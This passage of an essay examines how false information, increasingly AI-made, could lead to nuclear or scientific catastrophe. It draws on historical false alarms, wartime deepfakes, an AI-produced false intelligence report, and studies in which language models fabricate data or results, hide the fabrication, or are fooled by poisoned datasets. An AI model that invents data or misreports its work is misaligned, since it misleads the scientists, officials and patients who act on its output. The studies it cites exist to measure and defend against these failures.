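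Other countries publish less. China gives authority over its nuclear weapons to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, while India and Pakistan have command committees led by their prime ministers. A state might also give field commanders advance permission to launch in certain circumstances, such as losing contact with the capital. A forger would then need only to convince a commander that those circumstances had arisen. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a talk to the Pugwash disarmament conference, Lin (2025) included such delegation among the arrangements to consider when judging how AI affects nuclear risk.

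The closest wartime cases of forged orders did not involve nuclear weapons. In March 2022, a video on a Ukrainian news website appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender. His office, which had warned of such a fake before the war, immediately disowned it, according to Brookings' *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023). The Ukrainian army kept fighting, as one would expect, since soldiers take orders from their commanders. In 2023, some Russian border regions received a broadcast in which a fake Vladimir Putin declared martial law. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) explains that both fakes depended on hacking. Neither is therefore a case of information operations alone.

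### From warning to decision

Forged evidence could reach a leader through many more channels. American long-range missiles can hit their targets within half an hour, and Russian missiles take about as long to reach the United States. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for verifying an attack and choosing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. The leader gets only part of that time because other steps use up some of it.

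Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines first, usually within a minute or so of launch. Ground radars pick up the missiles later, when they rise above the horizon. American officers check whether the two kinds of sensor agree, since a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Meanwhile, Dumbacher explains, officials check activity at foreign bases, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media posts and news from the scene. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to tell the president and how to present it. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond.

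American and Russian forces can both launch on warning, which means firing as soon as they detect incoming missiles, before any land. They would do this because missiles in fixed silos might not survive the attack. But current American policy also allows the president to wait until after the first weapon strikes, and submarines at sea could still retaliate.

Newer weapons leave leaders less time to decide how to respond. Hypersonic glide vehicles aren't much faster than older missiles, but they manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. AI Frontiers estimates that they cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. It also points out that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days, but there was time to discard them.

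A missile attack is one of the hardest things to fake with messages alone, because messages can't produce the heat that satellites detect or an echo on radar. It's easier to fake evidence about questions that sensors can't settle, such as whether an exercise is cover for an invasion, who set off an explosion, or whether a foreign leader has decided on war. Dumbacher imagines an American president who, after watching a deepfake, mistakes Russian missile tests for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an assault on American allies.

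A fake could also change how officials interpret a real sensor error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely to sound during an attack as at any other time. On a quiet day, officials might put the chance of an attack at one in a million, so the alarm would raise their estimate only to about one in 1,000. If a week of false mobilisation reports had already raised their estimate to one in 100, the same alarm would raise it to about 91%. A forger could therefore make officials more likely to believe a false alarm without having to convince anyone beforehand that missiles were in the air.

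### Alarms that people caught in time

Such mistakes have happened several times. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command and several other American headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the attack wasn't real. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. Bomber crews started their engines, but the number of missiles on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense, and again the sensors showed nothing.

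On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't begin a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Dumbacher writes that the Soviet leaders would have had reason to retaliate if Petrov had not called it a false alarm. They might not have done so, since they too could have waited for the radar.

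Petrov relied on his sense of what an enemy would plausibly do, and a campaign of fakes could distort that sense. After days of convincing fake reports that the Americans were planning a small strike to kill the Soviet leadership, a warning of five missiles would have seemed much less absurd.

A false alarm can also happen because a true message fails to arrive. In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase, and he conferred with his commanders until the rocket's path showed that it wasn't heading for Russia.

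All four alarms came from accidents. Nobody had designed the 1979 scenario to fool someone who called the radar stations to check. A deliberate deceiver would expect that check and might try to corrupt it, for instance with false reports from supposed witnesses near a missile base. These cases are therefore stronger evidence about checks that a forger can't tamper with, such as radar, than about checks that depend on what people say.

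### Hoaxes and false claims

The impostor who came closest to deceiving a nuclear-armed government used only a telephone. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, called President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, reached the real Mukherjee, who told her he had not made the call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had used a mobile phone in his prison cell.

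The threat was believable because Indian officials were already blaming militants based in Pakistan. With today's tools, the caller could also have copied Mukherjee's voice. The call completed the first two steps of the chain from message to mass harm and part of the third, since the air force went on alert before anyone had verified the call. But an alert is reversible, and a phone call between people who knew each other was enough to end this one.

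In December 2016 a little-known website published an invented story in which a former Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story gave the wrong name for Israel's current defence minister. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, still responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry publicly replied that the threat was fictitious, and the matter ended there. Asif's ministry could have checked the story, but he apparently didn't ask it to. He only wrote a post, though, and people may take less care over a post than over an order.

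Russia's claims of October 2022 went much further. Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine, and Ukraine threatened to trap about 25,000 of their soldiers on the west bank of the Dnipro river. *Six Days in October*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what followed. On 23 October the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and told them that Ukraine was preparing to use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Over the next days Russia's most senior general made similar calls, the head of its radiological defence forces announced preparations for fighting on contaminated ground, and Putin repeated the claim on the day he oversaw the annual nuclear exercise. The urgent warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October.

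Bunn (2022), in *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*, rebuts the claim point by point and shows that there was never any evidence for it. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises the political scientist Polina Sinovets's argument that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare a justification for using a small nuclear weapon. She argues that he did so to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while his troops withdrew. CSIS is less sure of the motive and offers five explanations, including preparation for nuclear use, an attempt to frighten Russians into supporting the war, and sincere belief in the claim. It regards a deliberate threat as one of the weaker explanations, because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces.

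If Russian leaders believed the story, they may have been acting on bad intelligence, and forged evidence would work the same way. If they made it up, the false message served as an excuse and didn't need to fool the governments that received it. Authenticating the calls wouldn't have helped in either case, because they really did come from Shoigu.

The American response limited the danger. Officials publicly rejected the claim, but PBS reported that the State Department saw no reason to change the country's nuclear posture. CSIS credits the government with relying almost entirely on words and private diplomacy, because if Russia was genuinely afraid, a show of force might have seemed to confirm its fears. American officials also asked India and China to publicly oppose the use of nuclear weapons, and later said this pressure had helped deter Putin.

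| Incident | False or mistaken evidence | Most serious response | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1979 | Training scenario on live screens | Fighters and emergency command plane took off | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| US, 1980 | Faulty chip | Bomber crews started engines | Sensors showed nothing, and the figures made no sense |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Warning went to senior officers | Duty officer's judgement, no radar confirmation |
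| Russia, 1995 | Research rocket | President's nuclear briefcase activated | Rocket's path |
| Pakistan, 2008 | Hoax phone call | Air force on high alert | Phone call to the real minister |
| Pakistan, 2016 | Invented news story | Minister's nuclear reminder on Twitter | Public denial by Israel |
| Russia and NATO, 2022 | "Dirty bomb" claim | Western planning for a Russian nuclear strike | Western governments rejected it from the start |

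### Synthetic media in recent wars

None of the incidents before 2022 involved AI. Since then, synthetic media has become common in wars involving nuclear powers. During four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people flooded social media with AI-made satellite images and false footage of strikes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also describes a fake audio clip in which a Pakistani commander appeared to make a nuclear declaration. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in the Senate by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper.

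The fake audio deserves attention because both countries have nuclear weapons and a missile could travel between their capitals in minutes. But there is no sign that either government took the clip seriously. AI may have helped in that crisis, since analysts reportedly used software to interpret activity at Pakistani bases that they might otherwise have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

Iran and Israel fought a twelve-day war in June 2025. Tariq (2025), in *US strikes on Iran spark fresh wave of disinformation*, found AI-made images that supposedly showed Iran testing nuclear bombs. EDMO, a European fact-checking network, reported that Iranian officials and state media repeated one false claim for weeks before state television retracted it on 10 July and called it an Israeli psychological operation.

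The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 produced far more fakes. Five days in, the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh thought it might already have set a record for viral AI-generated videos and images, EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports. The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated posts in two weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict*. Governments made or spread many of them. One was a video of a burning skyscraper in Bahrain, which The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* traces to accounts linked to Iran's government. Iranian state media and officials circulated it on 2 March. It had several million views before fact-checkers exposed it, Washington Examiner's *Iran’s AI disinformation campaign* reports.

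Another fake showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. PolitiFact reports that Donald Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both cited it as an example of Iranian deception. A president can easily check on his own ship, so a skilled forger would choose something harder to check, such as what an enemy has decided or what happened in a city where the president has no reliable witnesses.

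Fakes can also make people doubt the truth. In March 2026 a false story spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in an Iranian attack and that the American and Israeli governments were using AI to make him seem alive. Ayon and Hosen, in *AI fakes and recycled footage fuel disinformation surge*, describe one post that gained thousands of likes. Similar doubt among officials could be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. A leader who appears on video to say that he is alive, in control and not planning an attack can calm the other side only if it believes the video is real.

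So far these fakes have mostly exaggerated victories, which helps morale at home. Leaders sometimes repeat them, but they risk little by doing so and don't necessarily believe them. The wars don't show that a leader has ordered an attack because of a fake.

### Lin's three scenarios

Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher who gave the Pugwash talk, made the most direct case for concern in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026. He first argues that language models can cheaply produce enormous amounts of text, and increasingly images and video, and that people need little expertise to use them, so many more groups can now attempt a deception that once required an intelligence service.

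Lin also argues that analysts have to treat every plausible lead as potentially important, so a flood of false leads takes up their time when a crisis has already left them with less. People under that pressure fall back on quick judgements and familiar assumptions. His strongest claim, in an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, is that synthetic material shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, often more than traditional intelligence does. A fake report of something very unlikely could then lead to a decision with enormous consequences.

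A flood of fake reports can keep a team from checking the true ones. Suppose a team can check 50 reports an hour and normally receives 40. If a forger adds 400 plausible fakes an hour, even ones that aren't very convincing, the team can check only about 11% of what arrives. Most of the true reports then go unread, possibly including those that would have contradicted the fakes.

Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists the settings of Lin's three hypothetical scenarios: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that leads to a crisis in Europe. Drollette describes AI in these scenarios as a threat multiplier that shapes what each side perceives, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear powers use to show one another their intentions. In each setting, both sides already expect that the other might attack, so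 a forger would only have to add to that expectation.

A forger would have different opportunities in each of the three settings. In a Taiwan crisis, Chinese and American forces would be operating close together, and a false report of a sinking could reach both capitals before the crews involved had reported what happened. North Korea has few satellites and a small arsenal that it fears losing. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system, so false evidence that an attack on the leadership had begun would be especially dangerous. The European case has a partial precedent in Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 during which the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously the Soviet Union feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

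Lin's claim that fakes often outweigh traditional intelligence is the weakest part of his argument. Dumbacher offers some support, noting that Trump and many of his advisers repost deepfakes and that policymakers may trust what they see on their own phones over an intelligence assessment. But reposting a picture is very different from acting on it against professional advice. A flood of fakes might also reduce the risk Lin fears, because officials who have seen a hundred false videos in a week may refuse to believe the next one. That could make them miss a real attack, but it would also make them less likely to believe a false report of one.

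### When an official's own AI is wrong

A false report carries more weight if it comes from inside the government. In the spring of 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI. According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the military had prepared to intercept and board the ship.

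*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter summary of the CNN investigation, reports that the analyst, at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when someone examined the report more closely and officials cancelled the operation.

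This incident is the best available evidence of how far a false message from an AI can travel through a modern military, although it wasn't an information operation, because nobody meant to deceive. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it gave officers who might have questioned a chatbot's answer a document in the format they were used to trusting. Dumbacher mentions that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, takes the simple precaution of marking its reports when a machine generated the content.

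It is less clear how close the error came to causing a war. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the case could have led to human extinction. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the incident. Boarding a ship is also several steps short of a nuclear exchange. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons materials to Iran. After weeks of pressure, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found no such materials. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding without China's consent, in the middle of another war, would have been more dangerous, but both governments would still have had hours or days to limit the damage.

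Generative AI can also mislead planners more gradually. If a program keeps producing scenarios in which China responds to a naval patrol with nuclear weapons, planners may come to see that response as normal. The program may also confidently label an ambiguous act as a sign of hostile intent. When Iran fired at an American base in Qatar in 2025, it arranged the strike to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised its restraint, but a program might have recorded only an attack. If one side raises its alert level because of a program's forecast, the other may do the same, which would make the forecast seem correct.

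### People who start wars

AI Frontiers argues that AI won't launch nuclear weapons by itself. No data exist for training a system to fight a nuclear war, an enemy could manipulate its inputs, and American law calls for a human to remain in the decision. The Chinese and American presidents agreed on the same principle in 2024. A review of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects by the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. But the main argument is that leaders who wouldn't let a machine choose a judge won't let one decide whether to fight a nuclear war.

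The essay nevertheless concludes that AI is making nuclear war more likely, because it feeds arms races, leaves less time for decisions and makes people more likely to misjudge one another. It notes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) similarly concludes that current systems could worsen human blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information, even if nobody intends harm.

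The agreement between these sceptical and worried accounts shows the limits of a rule about human control. A person who makes the final decision is a safeguard against a faulty machine, but is also the person a forger would try to deceive. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would blindly follow an AI's advice against his own judgement. That is probably right, but in the Chinese ship case, the officers who prepared the boarding thought they were relying on a human analyst. A leader who rejected every machine's advice could likewise still act on a machine's mistake if enough people had approved it before it reached him.

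Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command entirely, and have humans confirm any missile launch. She also suggests that future presidents might have to consult leaders of Congress before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence officers time to check the information behind it. She argues that the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because it could retaliate even after absorbing an attack. Consultation would add people who might notice a deception, though it would help less if they had all seen the same false briefing. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic*, likewise relies more on institutions than on detection software for protection against deepfakes.

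### How reassuring is the record?

No fake message is known to have caused the use of a nuclear weapon. One reason is that warnings can be checked. The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 each came from a single source, and other sensors did not confirm them. Leaders also have a strong incentive to wait. A mistaken launch would start the war they feared, while a country with submarines at sea can retaliate later if the attack is real. This incentive is weaker for a small nuclear power, or for a leader who thinks the first strike will kill him.

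However, had any of the alarms led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. Five serious false alarms would all end safely about 95% of the time if each had a 1% chance of causing such a war, and about 17% of the time if each had a 30% chance. A safe record would therefore ordinarily favour the 1% figure by more than five to one. But some philosophers argue that if nobody would be left to study a worse record, we can learn very little from a safe one, because anyone looking back would always find it. Others reply that survival was not guaranteed, so it still counts as evidence.

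Survivorship bias matters less for smaller nuclear wars. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, or a single Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine, would have left billions of people alive to record it. The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore evidence that false messages rarely lead to one. But most of those years came before synthetic media was easy to make and before analysts used chatbots.

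Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence, but the published ones have tested other things. In a King's College London study described by AI Frontiers, language models acting as leaders turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This is weak evidence of how a human leader would react to a deepfake. In a 2024 crisis game about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, human players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. That is mildly encouraging, but the players knew the advice came from an AI. Nobody seems to have published a game in which experienced officials receive forged evidence among real reports, without warning and with only minutes to decide.

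## Could AI mislead scientists into causing a disaster?

Scientists usually have far more time to check a false result than a leader has to check a false report of an attack. But a false result they miss can enter medical guidelines, safety rules and weapons programmes, where thousands of people act on it, believing it is true.

An AI could fill the scientific literature with bad papers and data, plant one false result where it changes medicine or policy, or get a laboratory to unknowingly make something dangerous. Experiments show that AI systems can already produce convincing bad research. False results contributed to many deaths long before AI, though the number is disputed. No laboratory is known to have unknowingly built something that could kill millions.

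### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. Reviewers mostly judge the text and rarely repeat the experiments. Several large AI conferences have recently tried AI-assisted reviews, as Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah note in *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026).

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI author could fool AI reviewers. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 write papers about AI research without running any experiments. It invented results, graphed them and wrote them up in the usual format. Three other OpenAI models then scored the papers. To set two realistic pass marks, the researchers had the same models score 200 real submissions to a leading conference. The stricter pass mark matched the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%.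 Submissions that scored above the looser one had at least an even chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

| GPT-5's tactic | Passed the stricter mark | Passed the looser mark | At least one reviewer questioned the paper's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim extraordinary improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polish the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
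| Hide a gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| Choose flattering comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| All five together | 52% | 69% | 52% |

Even the least successful tactic got fabricated papers accepted about as often as the conference accepted real ones. The reviewers often noticed a problem but passed the paper anyway. With three of the six tactics, o4-mini gave a passing score to every paper it had flagged for integrity concerns.

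In a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, asking the reviewers to look for fabrication raised the share of papers that drew at least one warning from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share they accepted from 28% to 44%. The best of six combinations of model and detection method was right 67% of the time. The other five were right 45% to 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One model caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also labeled 84% of the real ones as fabricated.

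No humans reviewed these papers, and the AI reviewers were 2025 models that could not run code or look anything up. A bad paper accepted at an AI conference would also harm hardly anyone. The experiment matters more if AI systems come to both write and judge research, because a false result could then enter the literature without a person reading it closely.

### Invented data without a forger

AI systems can also produce false results when nobody wants them to. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that had no honest solution, such as analysing a data file that contained only column headings. The right response was to stop and explain why. The researchers judged that the models committed outright misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (16%). Including less serious faults, they found problems in 34% of runs. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in one of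 its 33 runs and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12.

In one run, Claude reported that an empty file held 2,400 rows of measurements from industrial machines. It calculated average vibration and temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. In another run, Kimi filled the gaps in an incomplete laboratory notebook with invented steps for a chemical procedure, and attributed them to the scientific literature. A wrong temperature in such a procedure could cause an accident, and a chemist who followed it would be in the same danger whether or not anyone had meant to deceive the laboratory.

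The models' original instructions forbade them to stop or report failure. When the researchers removed that pressure from the missing-data tasks, hidden fabrication fell from 13 of 63 runs to 2. The models still invented data in 35 runs, down from 36, but were more open about it. The paper's summary suggests a higher rate, because it says that every model invented data when the dataset was empty. All the tasks were traps, so the results don't show how often AI systems invent data in ordinary research.

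Such faults are hard to catch from a finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two AI systems that carry out a whole study, from choosing a hypothesis to writing the paper. They invented a pattern-recognition task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Both systems sometimes created their own data, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper. Both also tended to report the experiments that had done best on the final test, which makes a method look better than it is. Neither system cheated by training on the test data.

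Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the program code and a log of what the system had done. They recommend that journals require both the code and the log. A human fraudster can withhold or forge a laboratory notebook, but an AI system's operator can record every step automatically, as long as the AI can't alter the record.

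### Poisoned data and manufactured doubt

Someone might be able to lead scientists to a particular false conclusion by planting altered data, without writing a paper. Gyevnár and colleagues took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered them to support false conclusions. They added misleading descriptions and put the altered versions where AI research agents would find them. To avoid misleading anyone else, they used private storage that looked public to the agents. They then gave agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ordinary research questions that didn't mention the datasets.

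The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of 450 runs. They reported the false conclusion without any caveat in about half of all runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6%. The attack succeeded most often against Google's agent (62%) and least often against OpenAI's (31%). It worked equally well whether the aim was to deny a real effect or to exaggerate it. Some agents that found both versions of a dataset criticised the methods behind the genuine one.

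A simple defence worked well. Gyevnár and colleagues had the agents look for papers that cited each dataset, compare it with related data and check it for statistical oddities, among other things. The attacker never fully succeeded in 150 runs with this audit, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. But some of the most useful warning signs were crude, such as impossible values. A forger who knew about the audit could avoid those, though it would be harder to make false data agree with other researchers' data.

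An earlier attack targeted the networks of links between drugs, diseases and genes that researchers use to find drugs worth testing against a disease. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues built such a network from 3.8 million medical papers. A program called Scorpius, which relied on ChatGPT, wrote false abstracts (the short summaries at the start of papers) designed to add a false link to the network. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, one abstract was enough to move the pair from the top 1,000 candidates into the top ten.

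Scorpius did worse against strict filtering, and against networks built from peer-reviewed papers instead of preprints, which authors post online before review. It did better with rare and new drugs, because there was less genuine research to outweigh the lie. But a highly ranked drug must still go through laboratory tests and clinical trials before it reaches patients, so such an attack is more likely to waste researchers' time than to kill people.

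The tobacco industry showed how much harm a long campaign in the scientific literature might do. An executive at the American company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Gyevnár and colleagues describe how tobacco companies, and later other industries, paid for research, had employees or hired writers draft the papers, recruited academics to sign them, and hid their own role.

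The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the 20th century. Nobody knows how many of them would have quit, or never started, if the science had seemed settled sooner. If the doubt manufactured by tobacco companies accounted for even 2% of the deaths, it killed two million people, which would be a catastrophe. Information alone didn't cause those deaths, however, because the companies also made and sold an addictive product. Their campaign took decades and a lot of money. AI could make the papers and data much cheaper to produce, but it would not give millions of customers a reason to want the conclusion to be true, as smokers had.

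### False results that changed medicine

On 22 May 2020, the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 Covid-19 patients. It appeared to show that those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. Surgisphere, a small American company, supplied the data, which supposedly came from 671 hospitals. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial, and other researchers paused their own trials of the drug.

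Outside scientists soon noticed that the study reported more deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June. The pause probably did little harm to patients, because a large British trial found that the drug didn't help people in hospital with Covid-19.

The false result would have done more harm if the drug had worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 5,000 people a day and a drug could prevent a fifth of those deaths. If a false result kept the drug out of use for 13 days, the time *The Lancet* took to retract the paper, 13,000 people would die who could have been saved. It would have to keep the drug out of use for almost three years to cause a million deaths.

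Some false results do last that long. Starting in 1999, the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans published a series of trials called DECREASE, which seemed to show that taking beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, around the time of an operation protected patients. European guidelines recommended the drugs for many such patients, and Poldermans chaired the group that wrote the 2009 edition. In 2011 his hospital dismissed him for misconduct that included using fictitious data. He admitted making mistakes but denied deceiving anyone on purpose.

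Researchers at Imperial College London later set the DECREASE trials aside and pooled the nine trials they considered reliable. In those trials, starting beta-blockers before surgery raised the risk of death by 27%. In a 2014 article, two of the researchers, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, estimated that the guidelines might have caused 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The *European Heart Journal* published the article online and quickly took it down.

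The estimate is very uncertain. The statistical range around the 27% ran from about 1% to 60%. If deaths rise in proportion, that range alone would allow anything from about 30,000 to 1.8 million. Much of the evidence came from one large trial, POISE, which gave patients a high dose of a beta-blocker starting just before surgery. Defenders of the guidelines replied that they had recommended starting earlier with a lower dose. Nobody knows how many patients took the drugs because of the guidelines. There is strong evidence that Poldermans's trials were unreliable and reasonable evidence that they led to some deaths, but the figure of 800,000 is little more than a rough calculation.

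Even so, it suggests that a planted result could do the most harm where the extra deaths would be hard to notice. Operations are very common, and some patients die after them anyway, so no surgeon would notice if the death rate rose from, say, 2% to 2.5%. If the same number of extra deaths all happened in one hospital, people would notice within days. An AI that wanted to kill people this way would need a treatment that millions of people receive, a harm too small for any one doctor to see, and a committee willing to rely on the false evidence.

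### A false theory with a state behind it

A government can protect a false result from correction for much longer than a medical committee can. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, describes how the agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to convince Stalin that a seed treatment would double or triple crop yields. The Soviet government imposed his method on farmers and banned mainstream genetics. It didn't abandon him until 1964, about three decades later.

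China's government also adopted some of Lysenko's ideas, such as planting seeds very close together, during the Great Leap Forward. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed tens of millions of people. Historians mostly blame other causes, including forced collective farming and the seizure of grain. False data was another cause, because local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist and the state based the amount of grain it took on those reports.

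This is probably the closest precedent for a catastrophe caused by false figures. An AI could certainly produce false harvest reports, but villagers knew there was no grain, and the reports went uncorrected because the government punished people who told the truth. An AI limited to messages would have to find a government that already did this, or persuade one to start.

### Two Cold War deceptions

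The United States twice deceived the Soviet Union about weapons research, and may have encouraged the research it feared. The first operation lasted more than 20 years, according to the journalist David Wise in *Cassidy's Run* (2000), a C-SPAN interview about his book of that name. Joe Cassidy, an army sergeant, pretended to spy for Soviet military intelligence while working for the FBI. With the American military's approval, he handed over 45,000 pages of secret documents. In the 1960s, once the Soviets trusted him, he also gave them the formula for a nerve gas called GJ. American scientists had found it deadly but too unstable to store in weapons, and the military hoped Soviet chemists would waste time and money on it.

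The Soviet Union later developed a nerve agent called Novichok, which Wise describes as ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal. Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, revealed the programme. According to Penguin Random House's description of *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the deception "could have spurred" Moscow to create the agent, though Wise doesn't claim this in the interview.

There is good evidence that the deception happened. Wise interviewed about 200 people, including Cassidy, although the Pentagon refused to release its file. The evidence that it led to Novichok is weak, because no Soviet document connecting the two has become public and the Soviet Union, which had a large nerve-gas programme, had its own reasons to look for stronger agents.

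The second deception concerned biological weapons. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, reports a talk by Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme with Zilinskas. In the late 1960s the American army and the FBI used a double agent to mislead the Soviets about a weapons test in the Pacific and to suggest that the United States was continuing a vigorous biological programme. Nixon ended the real American programme in 1969. Officials cancelled the deception in the early 1970s, when the two countries were negotiating a ban on such weapons, but they couldn't take back what the Soviets had already heard, because a confession would have looked like another trick.

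In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans, had passed some of the false reports to Moscow. Leitenberg and Zilinskas go further in a passage that appears in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They think Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same, and that the deception "may have led to" a massive expansion of the anthrax programme. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book, is more cautious and says the deception may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed.

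The timing supports the cautious version. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff on a secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which called for preparations to match an American chemical and biological programme that did exist at the time. Between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to create a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas attributes this decision mostly to two insiders. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, wanted money to rebuild the biology that Lysenko had ruined, and General Yefim Smirnov wanted to save a programme that some other officers considered useless.

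Both men could make their case more easily if the Americans were still building such weapons. Soviet intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. True information also failed to change minds. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972, as they were being converted to cancer research, the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet records are still secret, so nobody can say how much the American deception influenced the programme. It probably strengthened the case for a programme that powerful people already wanted, but there is little evidence that the programme's existence depended on it.

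Nobody used the Soviet weapons in the Cold War, but in 1979 anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. If the false reports did increase anthrax production, they made such an accident more likely.

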